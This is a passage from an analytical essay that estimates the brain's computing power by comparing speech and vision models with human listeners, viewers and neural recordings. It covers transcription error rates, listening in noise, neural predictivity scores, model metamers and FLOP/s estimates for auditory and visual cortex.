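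In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) propose a second score that compares the meaning of the system's transcript with that of the correct one. When a system wrote "it is not" for "it is lovely", the WER was 33% and the error in meaning was 67%. When another added "yeah yeah yeah" to the end of a correct sentence, the WER was 50% and the error in meaning was 5%. A low WER is good evidence that a system has the words right, but a difference of a percentage point or two in WER between a system and a person may have little to do with hearing.

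### Early claims of human parity

Amodei and colleagues reported in 2015 that Deep Speech 2 was competitive with human workers on several standard test sets. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) made a stronger claim about telephone conversations, which are harder to transcribe because people hesitate, interrupt themselves and leave sentences unfinished. The paper used two sets of calls, Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

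Researchers had often cited a human error rate of 4% for such speech, but the figure came from a personal communication that nobody could trace to an experiment. To measure the rate, Microsoft added the test calls to one of the weekly batches of recordings it already sent to a transcription company, without telling the transcribers about the test. One person transcribed each call, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript.

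IBM doubted the result and repeated the human part of the test more carefully. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) chose three transcribers for the quality of their earlier work, had them work independently, and had a fourth check the transcripts.

| | Switchboard, WER (%) | CallHome, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
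| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber made about 40% fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, mostly by leaving out fewer words. By IBM's standard, neither company's system had reached human accuracy on CallHome or Switchboard. The Switchboard scores also overstate the systems' accuracy, because 36 of the 40 speakers in that test appear in the training data.

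The careful transcribers took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording to complete their first pass, and they listened to the audio three or four times. Checking added about twice the length of the recording. A functional estimate that uses their accuracy but assumes one second of brain activity for each second of speech could therefore be up to 16 times too high. The overestimate is probably smaller, since they must have spent much of the time typing.

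### Listening in noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, later tested British listeners, Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 on the same recordings in difficult conditions. Some sentences had a steady background hiss with the frequencies of speech, and others had pub noise. In some recordings the speaker wore a face mask. People beat every system except the largest Whisper, which beat them in every condition except pub noise. The University of Zurich, in its account of the experiment, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, describes the result in pub noise as a draw.

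The sentences gave few clues to the next word, so Whisper's advantage probably didn't come only from guessing from context. But when people missed words, they tended to write down the fragments they had understood, while Whisper often filled the gaps with a grammatical sentence that was completely wrong.

In a larger comparison, De Oliveira and colleagues compared speech recognition systems with 20 people. The listeners transcribed clips that averaged 11 seconds, and could pause and replay them. The noise had between a tenth and nearly twice the power of the speech. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER.

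| | Quiet (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| QuartzNet (19 million weights) | 94.6 | 58.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 96.1 | 70.2 |
| Whisper Base, English version | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 (600 million weights) | 97.0 | 95.0 |

In quiet, all the systems scored within three points of the listeners. In noise, the best and worst systems were nearly 37 points apart, so a test on clean recordings would have been a poor guide to which system matched people. The listeners came from varied backgrounds, and careful native speakers might have done better. But Parakeet beat the average listener by nearly ten points, so it could still have matched somewhat better listeners.

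Whether a system performs "as well as a person" also depends on the person. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested Arabic speech in noise. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, blind listeners got 85% of the words right, sighted listeners 60% and people with impaired hearing 25%. Averaged over all the noise levels, sighted listeners deleted 19% of words and inserted 6%, while Whisper deleted 7% and inserted 19%. Patman and Chodroff found the same gap-filling in English. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) found that Whisper was at least as accurate as listeners on second-language speech, but that its answers were also quite different from theirs, especially in heavy noise.

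There is less evidence on accents and echoes. Whisper handles accented English fairly well, but its accuracy varies with the speaker's first language. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) added room echoes to recordings, which raised the WER of Whisper's smallest version by 15.5 points and that of large-v3 by 2.3. Even without echoes, large-v3 got 29% of the words wrong in this test, far more than in most others, so the increases are more informative than the error rates themselves. The experiment did not test human listeners, but people usually understand speech in an echoing room with little trouble.

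The best scores on standard recordings have continued to improve. In the March 2026 results from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the best of 86 systems had an average WER of 5.42% on short English clips from audiobooks, meetings, talks and company earnings calls. Parakeet's was 6.05% and Whisper large-v3's was 7.44%. On longer recordings, the best system's WER was 7.32%.

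### Several people talking at once

Speech recognition systems still have difficulty with overlapping speech. Tawara and colleagues compared several on recordings of office meetings with three to seven speakers. A version of Whisper that first works out who is speaking had an error rate of 7.8% where one person spoke alone and 29.0% in segments with overlap. VibeVoice, which is built around a large language model, had error rates of 13.5% and 44.3%. It often transcribed only the loudest speaker and left out short remarks from the others.

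Dinner parties with background music were harder. VibeVoice had an error rate of 70.7% with a single microphone. A system that combined several microphones and separated the voices before transcribing them reduced this to 25.0%. Those microphones were spread around the room, so the system had more information about the voices' positions than two ears would provide.

*MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent systems on conversations, films, podcasts and recordings from cars. The best had a word error rate of 22.49%. Heavy overlap between speakers raised the word error rate by 27 to 39 percentage points compared with speech that had no overlap. The systems usually detected that someone was speaking, but they assigned only 31–63% of the overlapping speech to the right person.

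Overlapping speech causes fewer errors in other recordings. In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), which used recordings from glasses with built-in microphones, the average error for two-person conversations rose from 8.6% when less than 5% of the speech overlapped to 14.2% when more than 15% did. In *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition*, Yang, Taherian and colleagues (2025) reached a WER of 5.1% on computer-mixed pairs of audiobook recordings by separating the voices first.

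None of these scores on overlapping speech comes with a human score on the same recordings, and a person might also miss much of what seven people say across a table. The premise that models match human listeners is therefore well supported for one talker in moderate noise, but untested for conversations with overlapping speech, where people do much of their listening.

### What a transcript leaves out

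Speech is only one kind of sound that people recognise. The everyday sounds that Yamins lists in his lecture include a dog barking, keys jangling, water boiling, a siren and somebody chopping food. An ASR system ideally writes nothing for any of them. It also leaves out most of what a voice conveys besides words:

- **Who is speaking.** People recognise friends from a word or two. Some of the newer systems label the speakers in a conversation, but He and colleagues found that they confuse people with similar voices even when nobody overlaps.
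- **Emotion.** "That's fine" can be sincere or bitter, and the transcript is the same.
- **Pitch and music.** A melody consists of changes in pitch, and a transcript of a song keeps only the lyrics.
- **Separate sources.** A listener in a kitchen hears a radio, a tap and a conversation as three things, although their vibrations add together before they reach the eardrum.
- **Location.** People can tell roughly where a sound comes from without seeing its source.

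Location shows most clearly how much information an ASR system discards before it begins. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. With the ears about 20 centimetres apart and sound travelling at 343 metres a second, the delay is at most

0.2 / 343 ≈ 0.0006 seconds,

or 600 microseconds. If a sound straight ahead moves one degree to the side, the difference between the two paths is only 3.5 millimetres and the delay is about 10 microseconds. People can notice a shift of roughly this size. Whisper's spectrogram has one column every 10,000 microseconds. It also comes from a single channel, so there is no second ear to compare.

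Keeping the timing would make the input much larger. In *New Models of Human Hearing via Machine Learning*, a talk on his laboratory's work at MIT, McDermott says that the voltage in the ear's hair cells follows the sound wave up to about 4,000 cycles a second. Recording such a wave takes at least 8,000 values a second for each frequency band, 80 times as many as the spectrogram has. Including both ears would double that number.

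A larger input doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in compute. Suppose that a simple program divides the sound at each ear into 40 bands and samples each band 50,000 times a second. For each band it tries 60 delays, multiplies the left signal by the delayed right signal and adds up the products. The delay with the highest total indicates the direction. This takes

40 × 60 × 50,000 × 2 = 2.4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s,

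much less than a good ASR system uses. Echoes or several simultaneous sounds would easily confuse the program, just as blank walls and reflections would defeat the crude depth program described earlier. McDermott notes that traditional models of localisation usually can't locate sounds in real rooms.

### Networks trained to hear in other ways

McDermott's group has trained networks on several tasks that ASR leaves out. Each network receives the output of a fixed simulation of the cochlea, and training determines everything after that. None is trained on data about human behaviour, so any resemblance to people comes from the task, the training sounds and the simulated ear.

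The group's word-recognition network, described earlier, chooses among 600 words. The researchers tested it and human listeners in quiet and with four kinds of background noise at five levels, 21 conditions in all. Across these conditions, the network's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Both were less accurate with some backgrounds, such as a babble of voices, than with others.

For localisation, the group trained a network in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. It received sound from two simulated ears and had to output the direction of the source. The researchers then tested it on recordings made in a real room by a mannequin with microphones in its ears. It located the sounds about as well as people do.

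The network also reproduced the precedence effect, in which listeners judge a sound's direction mainly from its first arrival rather than from the echoes that follow. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the network in simulated rooms without echoes. In *Deep learning in alternate reality*, VanRullen (2022) considers this approach a promising way to link features of perception to features of the environment.

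A third network estimated the pitch of speech and musical instruments in noise. It responded to artificial tones much as people had in classic experiments, although its training included no such tones. The researchers then retrained the network with simulated hair cells whose voltage could follow the sound only up to 50 cycles a second instead of 3,000, and it no longer performed like a person. Fine timing, which a spectrogram for speech recognition discards, therefore seems to matter for human-like pitch perception.

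More recently, the group has studied how people follow one voice in a crowd. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to recognise the words of one talker in a binaural (two-ear) recording. The network receives a cue indicating which talker to follow and multiplies parts of its internal activity by factors that depend on the cue. This strengthens features that match the talker relative to the rest. Griffith and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint that the network matched human performance in a range of realistic conditions and could select a talker by voice or by location.

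Transcribing a meeting differs from ordinary listening because the system has to write down everybody's words. A person in a crowd usually follows one speaker and misses most of what the others say. If people attend to one voice at a time, speech recognition systems' errors on overlapping speech overstate how far the systems are from human hearing.

These results make it more plausible that networks can cover the rest of hearing, but they don't give us a single system that does. Each network handles a narrow task, so to estimate the compute for all of hearing, we would have to add up the compute of several networks or find out how much they could share. McDermott's group found some evidence of sharing when it searched for the best design for a network that recognises both words and kinds of music. The best design used the same early layers for both tasks and separate later layers.

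The networks also differ from people in ways that ordinary tests miss. The researchers generated artificial sounds that produced the same activity in one layer of a network as a recording of speech did. The network recognised the same word in both, but people could make out nothing in the artificial sounds matched to the deeper layers. Human-like accuracy on natural recordings therefore does not guarantee human-like hearing in general.

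Audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, may come closer to a general listener. In the SmartGlasses challenge, the best team's system correctly answered 88.8% of questions about two-person conversations, and an unmodified Qwen3-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, answered 69.9%. Because the questions were about conversations, these scores don't measure how well such models identify a boiling kettle or tell which side of the room it is on.

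### Language in the decoder

Speech recognition leaves out most of hearing, but it includes work that the auditory cortex doesn't do. Whisper's decoder has to spell words and predict which words go together and how English sentences usually continue. In the brain, this kind of knowledge depends largely on areas of the temporal and frontal lobes outside the auditory cortex.

Some newer systems go further and use a large language model, already trained on text, as the decoder. This model can also work as a text model without audio. Srivastav and colleagues found such decoders in five of the six most accurate systems with a known design, with the top-ranked system as the exception.

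We can estimate how much of Whisper's compute goes to language. The encoder of large-v3 has about 640 million weights and processes 50 positions for each second of sound. Using each weight once per position takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and comparing the positions with one another adds about 1.2 × 10¹⁰. The decoder has about 900 million weights but runs only three or four times a second at a normal speaking rate. It uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, mostly to process the encoder's output.

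The decoder therefore contains nearly 60% of the weights but uses about a sixth of the compute. Removing it would lower C from about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ to 7.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. Knowledge of language can take a lot of memory but few operations, as with Deep Speech 2's table of word sequences.

The encoder and decoder don't separate hearing from language cleanly, though. The encoder processes the whole 30-second window and may learn which sequences of sounds form likely words. The decoder may do some of the work of hearing, such as choosing which part of the sound to use next. The balance between encoder and decoder would also be very different in a system that used an 8-billion-weight language model as its decoder.

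### The estimate for two regions

For a current model's cost we can use Parakeet, since de Oliveira and colleagues compared it directly with listeners in noise. Its encoder merges the sound into 12.5 steps a second, and nearly all its weights are in the encoder. Using each weight once per step takes

600 million × 2 × 12.5 = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Its measured speed provides a check. Srivastav and colleagues found that Parakeet transcribes 3,390 seconds of sound in one second on an Nvidia A100, a processor that can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that such models typically use. The model can't need more than the processor supplies, so its cost is at most

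3.1 × 10¹⁴ / 3,390 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The calculated figure is a sixth of this limit, which is reasonable because processors rarely run at full speed.

The narrow choice of region is the primary auditory cortex, which has roughly 100 million neurons. That is about 0.6% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, and the cortex is 82% of the brain's mass, so the region is about 0.5% of the brain. This method keeps the cerebellum's many small neurons from distorting the share. The wide choice is the auditory and language cortex together, which Drexler took to be at least 1% of the brain.

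The table gives two estimates for each region, one assuming that transcription is all of the region's work and one assuming that it is only a fraction. That fraction is a fifth for the narrow region, as in the earlier example, and a tenth for the wide region, as Drexler assumed. The Whisper estimates include only the encoder for the narrow region and the whole model for the wide one.

| Model and region | C (FLOP/s) | Brain, if transcription is all the work (FLOP/s) | Brain, if it is part of the work (FLOP/s) |
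|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, primary auditory cortex | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Parakeet, auditory and language cortex | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Whisper large-v3 encoder, primary auditory cortex | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10¹³ |
| Whisper large-v3, auditory and language cortex | 9.2 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹³ |

The agreement in the last column is a coincidence of the round numbers used, since a fifth of 0.5% and a tenth of 1% are both 0.1% of the brain. If the auditory and language cortex were 5% of the brain and transcription still used a tenth of it, the estimate from Parakeet would fall to 3 × 10¹². If the cortex were 1% of the brain and transcription used a hundredth of it, the estimate would rise to 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

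Also, neither region does the same job as an ASR system. The primary area passes its results to other areas before a person understands a word, so equating it with a whole ASR system overstates its compute. The wide region does everything an ASR system does, but it also interprets sentences and plans speech.

Using a smaller model would lower every figure. Whisper Base matched the listeners in noise, and the same kind of count puts it at about 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, less than a quarter of Parakeet's compute. The larger models are more accurate than they need to be to match people on this test. But Whisper Base might fall behind people in harder conditions, such as echoing rooms, where Whisper's smaller versions lose more accuracy than its largest one.

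Neither region includes the auditory areas below the cortex, where much of hearing takes place. For example, the superior olive in the brainstem compares when a sound reaches each ear. Adding these areas would hardly change either region's share of the brain, since even the inferior colliculus has only about 400,000 neurons.

The small size of the auditory stations up to and including the inferior colliculus matters much more in an estimate based on locating sounds. Kurzweil divided the 10¹¹ calculations per second of Watts's software by 0.1% of the brain and got 10¹⁴. If these stations instead do all the locating, and have about 500,000 neurons, or 0.003% of those outside the cerebellum, the same software gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. This share is probably too small, because the auditory cortex also helps locate sounds. Neurons that compare arrival times to within microseconds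 may also each do more computation than most, in which case scaling up from them would overstate what the rest of the brain needs.

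## Do similar internal responses show the same computation?

Software can match people's answers using very different methods. In that case, as Carlsmith's example of the horse and wheelbarrow suggests, it may make no sense to ask what fraction of the brain's work the software does. A defender of the functional method can reply that the two are also similar internally. Researchers can use the activity inside a network to predict activity in a person's visual cortex when both receive the same photograph. If the network and the cortex represent the photograph in the same way, they may be doing the same work, and the network's operation count may be a fair guide to the cortex's.

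Neural predictivity, also called neural alignment, is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same input. The retinal networks discussed earlier were trained on recordings of the cells whose responses they had to predict. In the studies covered here, developers instead train a model on a task such as naming objects, and researchers fit only a final linear step to the brain data.

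### How researchers measure neural predictivity

A typical measurement goes as follows:

1. Researchers show the same pictures, or play the same sounds, to a model and to a person or animal, and record the responses of both.
2. They take one layer of the model and find weights that turn its activity into the response of one recorded site. The site may be a neuron, an electrode or a voxel, which is a small block of tissue in a brain scan.
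3. They use the same weights to predict the site's responses to pictures or sounds that they left out of step 2.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.
5. In many studies, they correct the result for noise in the recordings.

This resembles the linear readout for depth, with a brain response as the target instead of a distance. Let X be a table of the model's activity, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let Y be the brain's responses to the same pictures. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, choose the weights W that minimise

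‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a layer with 1,000 units could usually fit the responses to 100 pictures perfectly, including the noise, but would then fail to predict the responses to new pictures.

The noise correction is necessary because responses to the same input vary, as they do in the retina. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.45 with the recordings, and noise would limit even a perfect model to 0.6. The corrected correlation is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Squaring it gives the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for, about 56%. Different studies might therefore report the same result as 0.45, 0.75 or 56%.

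### Early results in vision and hearing

The idea became popular after Yamins and colleagues found, in a 2014 study of monkeys, that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that a network trained only to name objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict their responses directly. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT, and that better classifiers would also be better models of the brain.

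In 2018, Kell and colleagues reported a similar result for hearing. Their network, trained to classify speech and music, predicted brain scans of people listening to everyday sounds much better than a standard model built from fixed sound filters. Its middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and its deeper layers best predicted responses in the areas around it.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, tested whether this holds for audio networks in general. They compared nine publicly available models and ten of their own with brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 two-second sounds. They fitted the weights on 83 of the sounds and tested the predictions on the other 82, using ten different splits.

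Fifteen of the 19 models predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than the fixed filters did, and most models accounted for 60–75% of the explainable variance. The researchers then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps a model's design but destroys what it has learned. Every shuffled model did worse than the fixed filters, so the good predictions depended on training.

Tuckute and colleagues tested three speech recognition systems, including wav2vec 2.0 and a version of Deep Speech 2, and all three predicted activity in the auditory cortex less accurately than the group's own main networks. Drexler's lowest estimate for the whole brain, 10¹² FLOP/s, comes from Deep Speech 2, so defenders of that estimate can't cite a close match between the system's activity and the brain's.

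Training on clean recordings may be one reason. When the group retrained its own networks on speech without background noise, the networks predicted brain responses less well, even responses unrelated to speech. The training task also mattered. Networks trained on speech tasks best predicted responses selective for speech, while networks trained to label a wide range of sounds best predicted those selective for pitch and music. The best model overall was trained to recognise words, speakers and background sounds together. This fits the view that transcription is only part of what the auditory cortex does.

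*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* found a closer match between speech models and the brain. The models' layers correlated well with activity throughout the pathway from the auditory nerve to the speech areas of the cortex, and deeper layers matched higher areas better. The two results may be compatible, because this study examined speech processing, whereas Tuckute and colleagues used many kinds of sound. A speech model could represent speech much as the cortex does but represent other sounds, such as a dog's bark, poorly.

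### Do better vision models predict the brain better?

For several years, vision models that were better at naming objects also predicted IT better, but Linsley and colleagues show that this trend has ended. On Brain-Score, a public set of tests of how well models predict neural responses, the match with IT improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best models at that point explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate models have since predicted IT less well.

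A second set of monkey recordings showed the same pattern. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outscored people on ImageNet, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small 2019 network designed to run on phones. Linsley and colleagues also found that higher accuracy and more training data correlated with a better match among the less accurate models. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they examined, including the number of weights and layers, explained the differences in match.

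Those models came from many developers and differed in several ways at once. For a more controlled comparison, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models themselves and varied the design, the size and the amount of training data. They compared the models with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys, fitting the weights on 90% of the pictures and testing them on the rest. The average score across the four areas follows the curve

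S = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C / 10¹³)^−0.16,

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1 would be a perfect score. They also measured how closely the models' confusions between objects matched those of primates. That score follows

S = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 10¹³)^−0.06.

The table gives values calculated from the two curves. The middle row is about the training compute of ResNet-152.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Match with neurons | Match with behaviour |
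|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The models' match with neurons levels off at 0.48, however much compute developers use for training. That figure is a correlation divided by its highest possible value, so the models account for only about 23% of the explainable variance. Their match with behaviour keeps improving slowly. If the curve held that far, a behaviour score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP of training.

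Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 models trained by other groups, including CLIP and DINOv2, and the models' match with neurons levelled off too. Adding training data improved the match more than adding weights did. Scaling up only model size, with all the training data available, was predicted to raise the match to at most 0.44.

Raugel and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch and compared them with brain scans of eight people who each looked at 10,000 photographs. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Longer training also improved the match, and so did training on ordinary photographs instead of satellite or microscope images.

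So as models improve or grow, predictivity falls in one study, levels off in another and rises in the third. Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Linsley and colleagues relate predictivity to accuracy on ImageNet, while Raugel and colleagues relate it to model size within one family. The monkey studies used electrodes in the ventral stream, while the scans of people covered much more of the cortex. In those scans, larger models improved predictions most in areas far from V1, including parts of the frontal lobe that the monkey studies did not cover.

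The scores are also on different scales. Raugel and colleagues average raw correlations over many voxels, including some that the model hardly predicts. Their average is 0.107, though their best voxel reached 0.45. DINOv3 is therefore not necessarily a much worse model of the brain than one that scores 0.48 on the monkey tests.

The size of the improvement matters more than its direction. In the DINOv3 family, 52 times as many weights raised the score by 11%, about what we would expect if the curve is nearly flat. The decline that Linsley and colleagues report is harder to explain by size alone, because Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau when they controlled the training. Recent models may do worse because of how developers train them. None of the three studies suggests that making current models larger will soon produce a nearly full account of the visual cortex.

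### Different tasks can fit the same recordings

Researchers regard the ventral stream as the brain's object-naming pathway partly because classifiers predict its responses well. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, using computer-drawn pictures of single objects against random backgrounds. They trained copies of ResNet-50 on the same pictures, varying only the required output.

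A network that learned to name 117 categories of object scored 0.412 on average across V1, V2, V4 and IT. One that learned to estimate only a single number, the object's distance, scored 0.399. A network trained on all the categories and spatial properties together scored 0.411. For comparison, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 0.430.

The scores could be similar because the networks learned similar things, or because the test is too coarse to tell them apart. To find out, Xie and colleagues compared the networks with one another. Networks trained on different tasks often differed no more in their early and middle layers than networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, but they diverged in the last few layers.

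The training pictures seem to be part of the reason. A network trained only to estimate distance represented the object's category better when the pictures showed many categories rather than one. To judge distance from size, for example, it helps to know whether the object is a car or a cup. This supports earlier evidence that a network trained for one visual task can do much of the work needed for another. That would raise k, the fraction of the region's work that the model does.

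However, we can't infer from neural predictivity which task a region performs. The ventral stream might specialise in naming objects, in locating them, or in providing information for both. The near tie also depends on which recordings are used. On five other IT tests, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than the category-trained ones on two and better on one.

### Prediction by coincidence

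In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues asked whether deep networks are the right kind of model for human vision. Linsley and colleagues take up the same question. Good predictions of brain activity don't settle it, because a model can predict a neuron's activity without responding to the same thing as the neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to animals, and every animal in a set of photographs is standing on grass. A model unit that responds to green texture will predict the neuron's responses well, even on held-out photographs, because the animals in those are standing on grass too. To tell the two apart, we would need a picture of an animal in snow or of an empty lawn. Tuckute and colleagues accept that accurate predictions show only that the model's features are correlated with the brain's features for the sounds or pictures in the test.

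Such a coincidence is more likely because the regression gives large weights to the units that help predict brain responses and small weights to the rest, so a model can score well even if much of its activity has no counterpart in the brain. Tuckute and colleagues therefore used a second measure with no weights to fit. For every pair of sounds, they calculated how much the two responses differed in the model and how much they differed in the brain, then checked whether the two sets of differences agreed.

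The second measure ranked the models in much the same order as the first, and most trained models again did better than the fixed filters. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that the results don't come only from the flexibility of regression. But the models' advantage over the filters was small, and all of them fell far short of the agreement between one person's brain and the average of the others. The pattern of activity in a whole layer is evidently much less brain-like than the best weighted sums of that activity.

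To address the broader question, Linsley and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with an additional objective that rewarded them for relying on the parts of a picture that people had painted in the online game described earlier. These networks matched IT better than networks with ordinary training. Deep networks can therefore become better models of vision, which is a good reason not to reject them as a class. The experiment also confirms that the objection holds for ordinary classifiers, which can name objects accurately using features that people don't rely on.

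### Pictures that only the model recognises

A more direct way to find such differences is to search for inputs that a model can't tell apart. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks:

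1. They ran a network on a natural picture and recorded the activity of one layer.
2. They started a new picture from random noise.
3. They changed its pixels little by little, leaving the network's weights alone, until it produced almost the same activity in that layer.
4. They checked that the match was much closer than for two randomly chosen pictures, and that the network gave both pictures the same label.

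Every later layer then also responds almost identically to the natural picture and its metamer, because it receives almost the same input for both.

People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell with later layers. For the last layers, it was close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. The same pattern appeared in ten object-recognition networks, five of them trained on larger datasets, and in networks trained without labels.

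To recognise objects, a system must ignore some differences, such as a change in the angle from which we see a dog. Metamers show which differences a network ignores, and these networks evidently ignore many that matter to people. The test is also fairly lenient, because people only have to be able to name the object in the metamer, which doesn't need to look identical to the original.

Networks that scored high on neural predictivity also failed in this way. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a public test of neural prediction at the time of the experiment. The artificial sounds described earlier, which people couldn't recognise, were also metamers. Feather and colleagues found the same failure in the two network designs that Tuckute and colleagues used, even though those designs predicted auditory cortex responses better than the fixed filters did.

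The two results are compatible because predictivity tests use natural pictures and sounds. A network and a brain can respond similarly to all of these but quite differently to a picture that no camera would produce. Metamers count against the claim that a classifier and the cortex extract the same information in the same way. They don't show that the classifier fails at its ordinary task, which also uses natural inputs.

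The metamers also don't show that a better model would need more compute. Feather and colleagues made them easier for people to recognise by changing either a network's training or its design, although they never became as recognisable as natural pictures. Changing only the training leaves the number of operations per picture the same. People also tended to recognise one network's metamers when other networks could. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from quirks of the individual network, which a different network of the same size might not share.

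### From predictivity to an operation count

Even if a model's activity matched the brain's perfectly, we couldn't infer how many operations the brain uses. For example, a program that sorts a list of 1,000 numbers by comparing every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while one that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones makes about 10,000. Both produce the same list, so someone who sees only the input and the result can't tell which program ran.

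Two sorting algorithms can produce the same final list but different half-sorted lists, so seeing the intermediate steps would help tell them apart. For the same reason, it matters that early layers of a network tend to match V1 and later layers tend to match higher areas. But the correspondence is loose. In DINOv3, the correlation between a brain area's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best predicts it is 0.38. Neural predictivity also compares activity at particular stages, not the operations that lead from one stage to the next.

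We can use the DINOv3 family to test how closely predictivity and compute are related. The table shows the estimated compute needed to run each model, calculated as it was earlier for the largest DINOv3 model, with 196 patches per picture. For the last column, we assume that the model processes ten pictures a second and does all the work of the visual cortex, which we take to be 10% of the brain.

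| Weights | FLOP per picture | Average correlation with brain scans | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 0.096 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 86 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.101 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.105 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 1.1 billion | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.107 | 4 × 10¹³ |

The models predict the brain almost equally well, but the compute estimates based on them differ by a factor of 52. Making k proportional to the correlation, to account for the larger models' better predictions, would reduce the factor only to 47.

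Predictivity can also change a great deal while compute stays the same. Training raised the average correlation between the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 model and the brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09, without changing the number of operations per picture. These figures come from a separate analysis, so we can't rank the model against those in the table. But tripling the score is a far larger effect than the 11% gained by a 52-fold increase in compute. Shuffling the weights of the audio models likewise ruined their predictions without changing their operation counts.

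The monkey recordings lead to the same conclusion for classifiers. Gokce and Schrimpf trained EfficientNet-B2, ResNet-152 and a large vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as patches. These need about 2 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁰ and 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, respectively, counting multiplications and additions separately and assuming the transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide. With enough training data, the model families approached similar levels of alignment with the neural recordings, even though their compute per picture varied 60-fold.

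If several models predict a brain region's activity equally well, the one that uses the least compute is the most useful for the functional method, because it shows that the activity they all predict doesn't require the larger models' compute. Neural predictivity can therefore lower the compute estimate for that part of the region's activity, but a large model's good score is not a reason to raise it.

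The activity that no model predicts is a bigger problem. The curve that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted never reaches 0.6, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute a model would need to score 0.6 on the monkey recordings instead of 0.48. So if the match has to include the neurons' signals, we can't extrapolate from current models to find r, the factor by which a model's compute would have to change to match the brain.

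How much compute the missing part needs depends on what it is. Some of it may come from feedback between brain areas, which most of these models lack. A network that ran all its layers five times for each picture would need five times the compute of a single run. Gokce and Schrimpf tested one network with feedback loops, CORnet-S, which had an advantage when training data was scarce, but the other designs caught up with more data. Different training might also capture the missing part with the same number of operations, as the networks trained on human-marked features suggest.

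## The cost of learning to see and hear

An untrained network does as many operations per picture as a trained one, but it recognises nothing. The estimates so far count the operations a trained model needs to run and leave out the much larger number used to train it. People also have to learn to see and hear, so we can compare how much compute and experience people and models need to learn.
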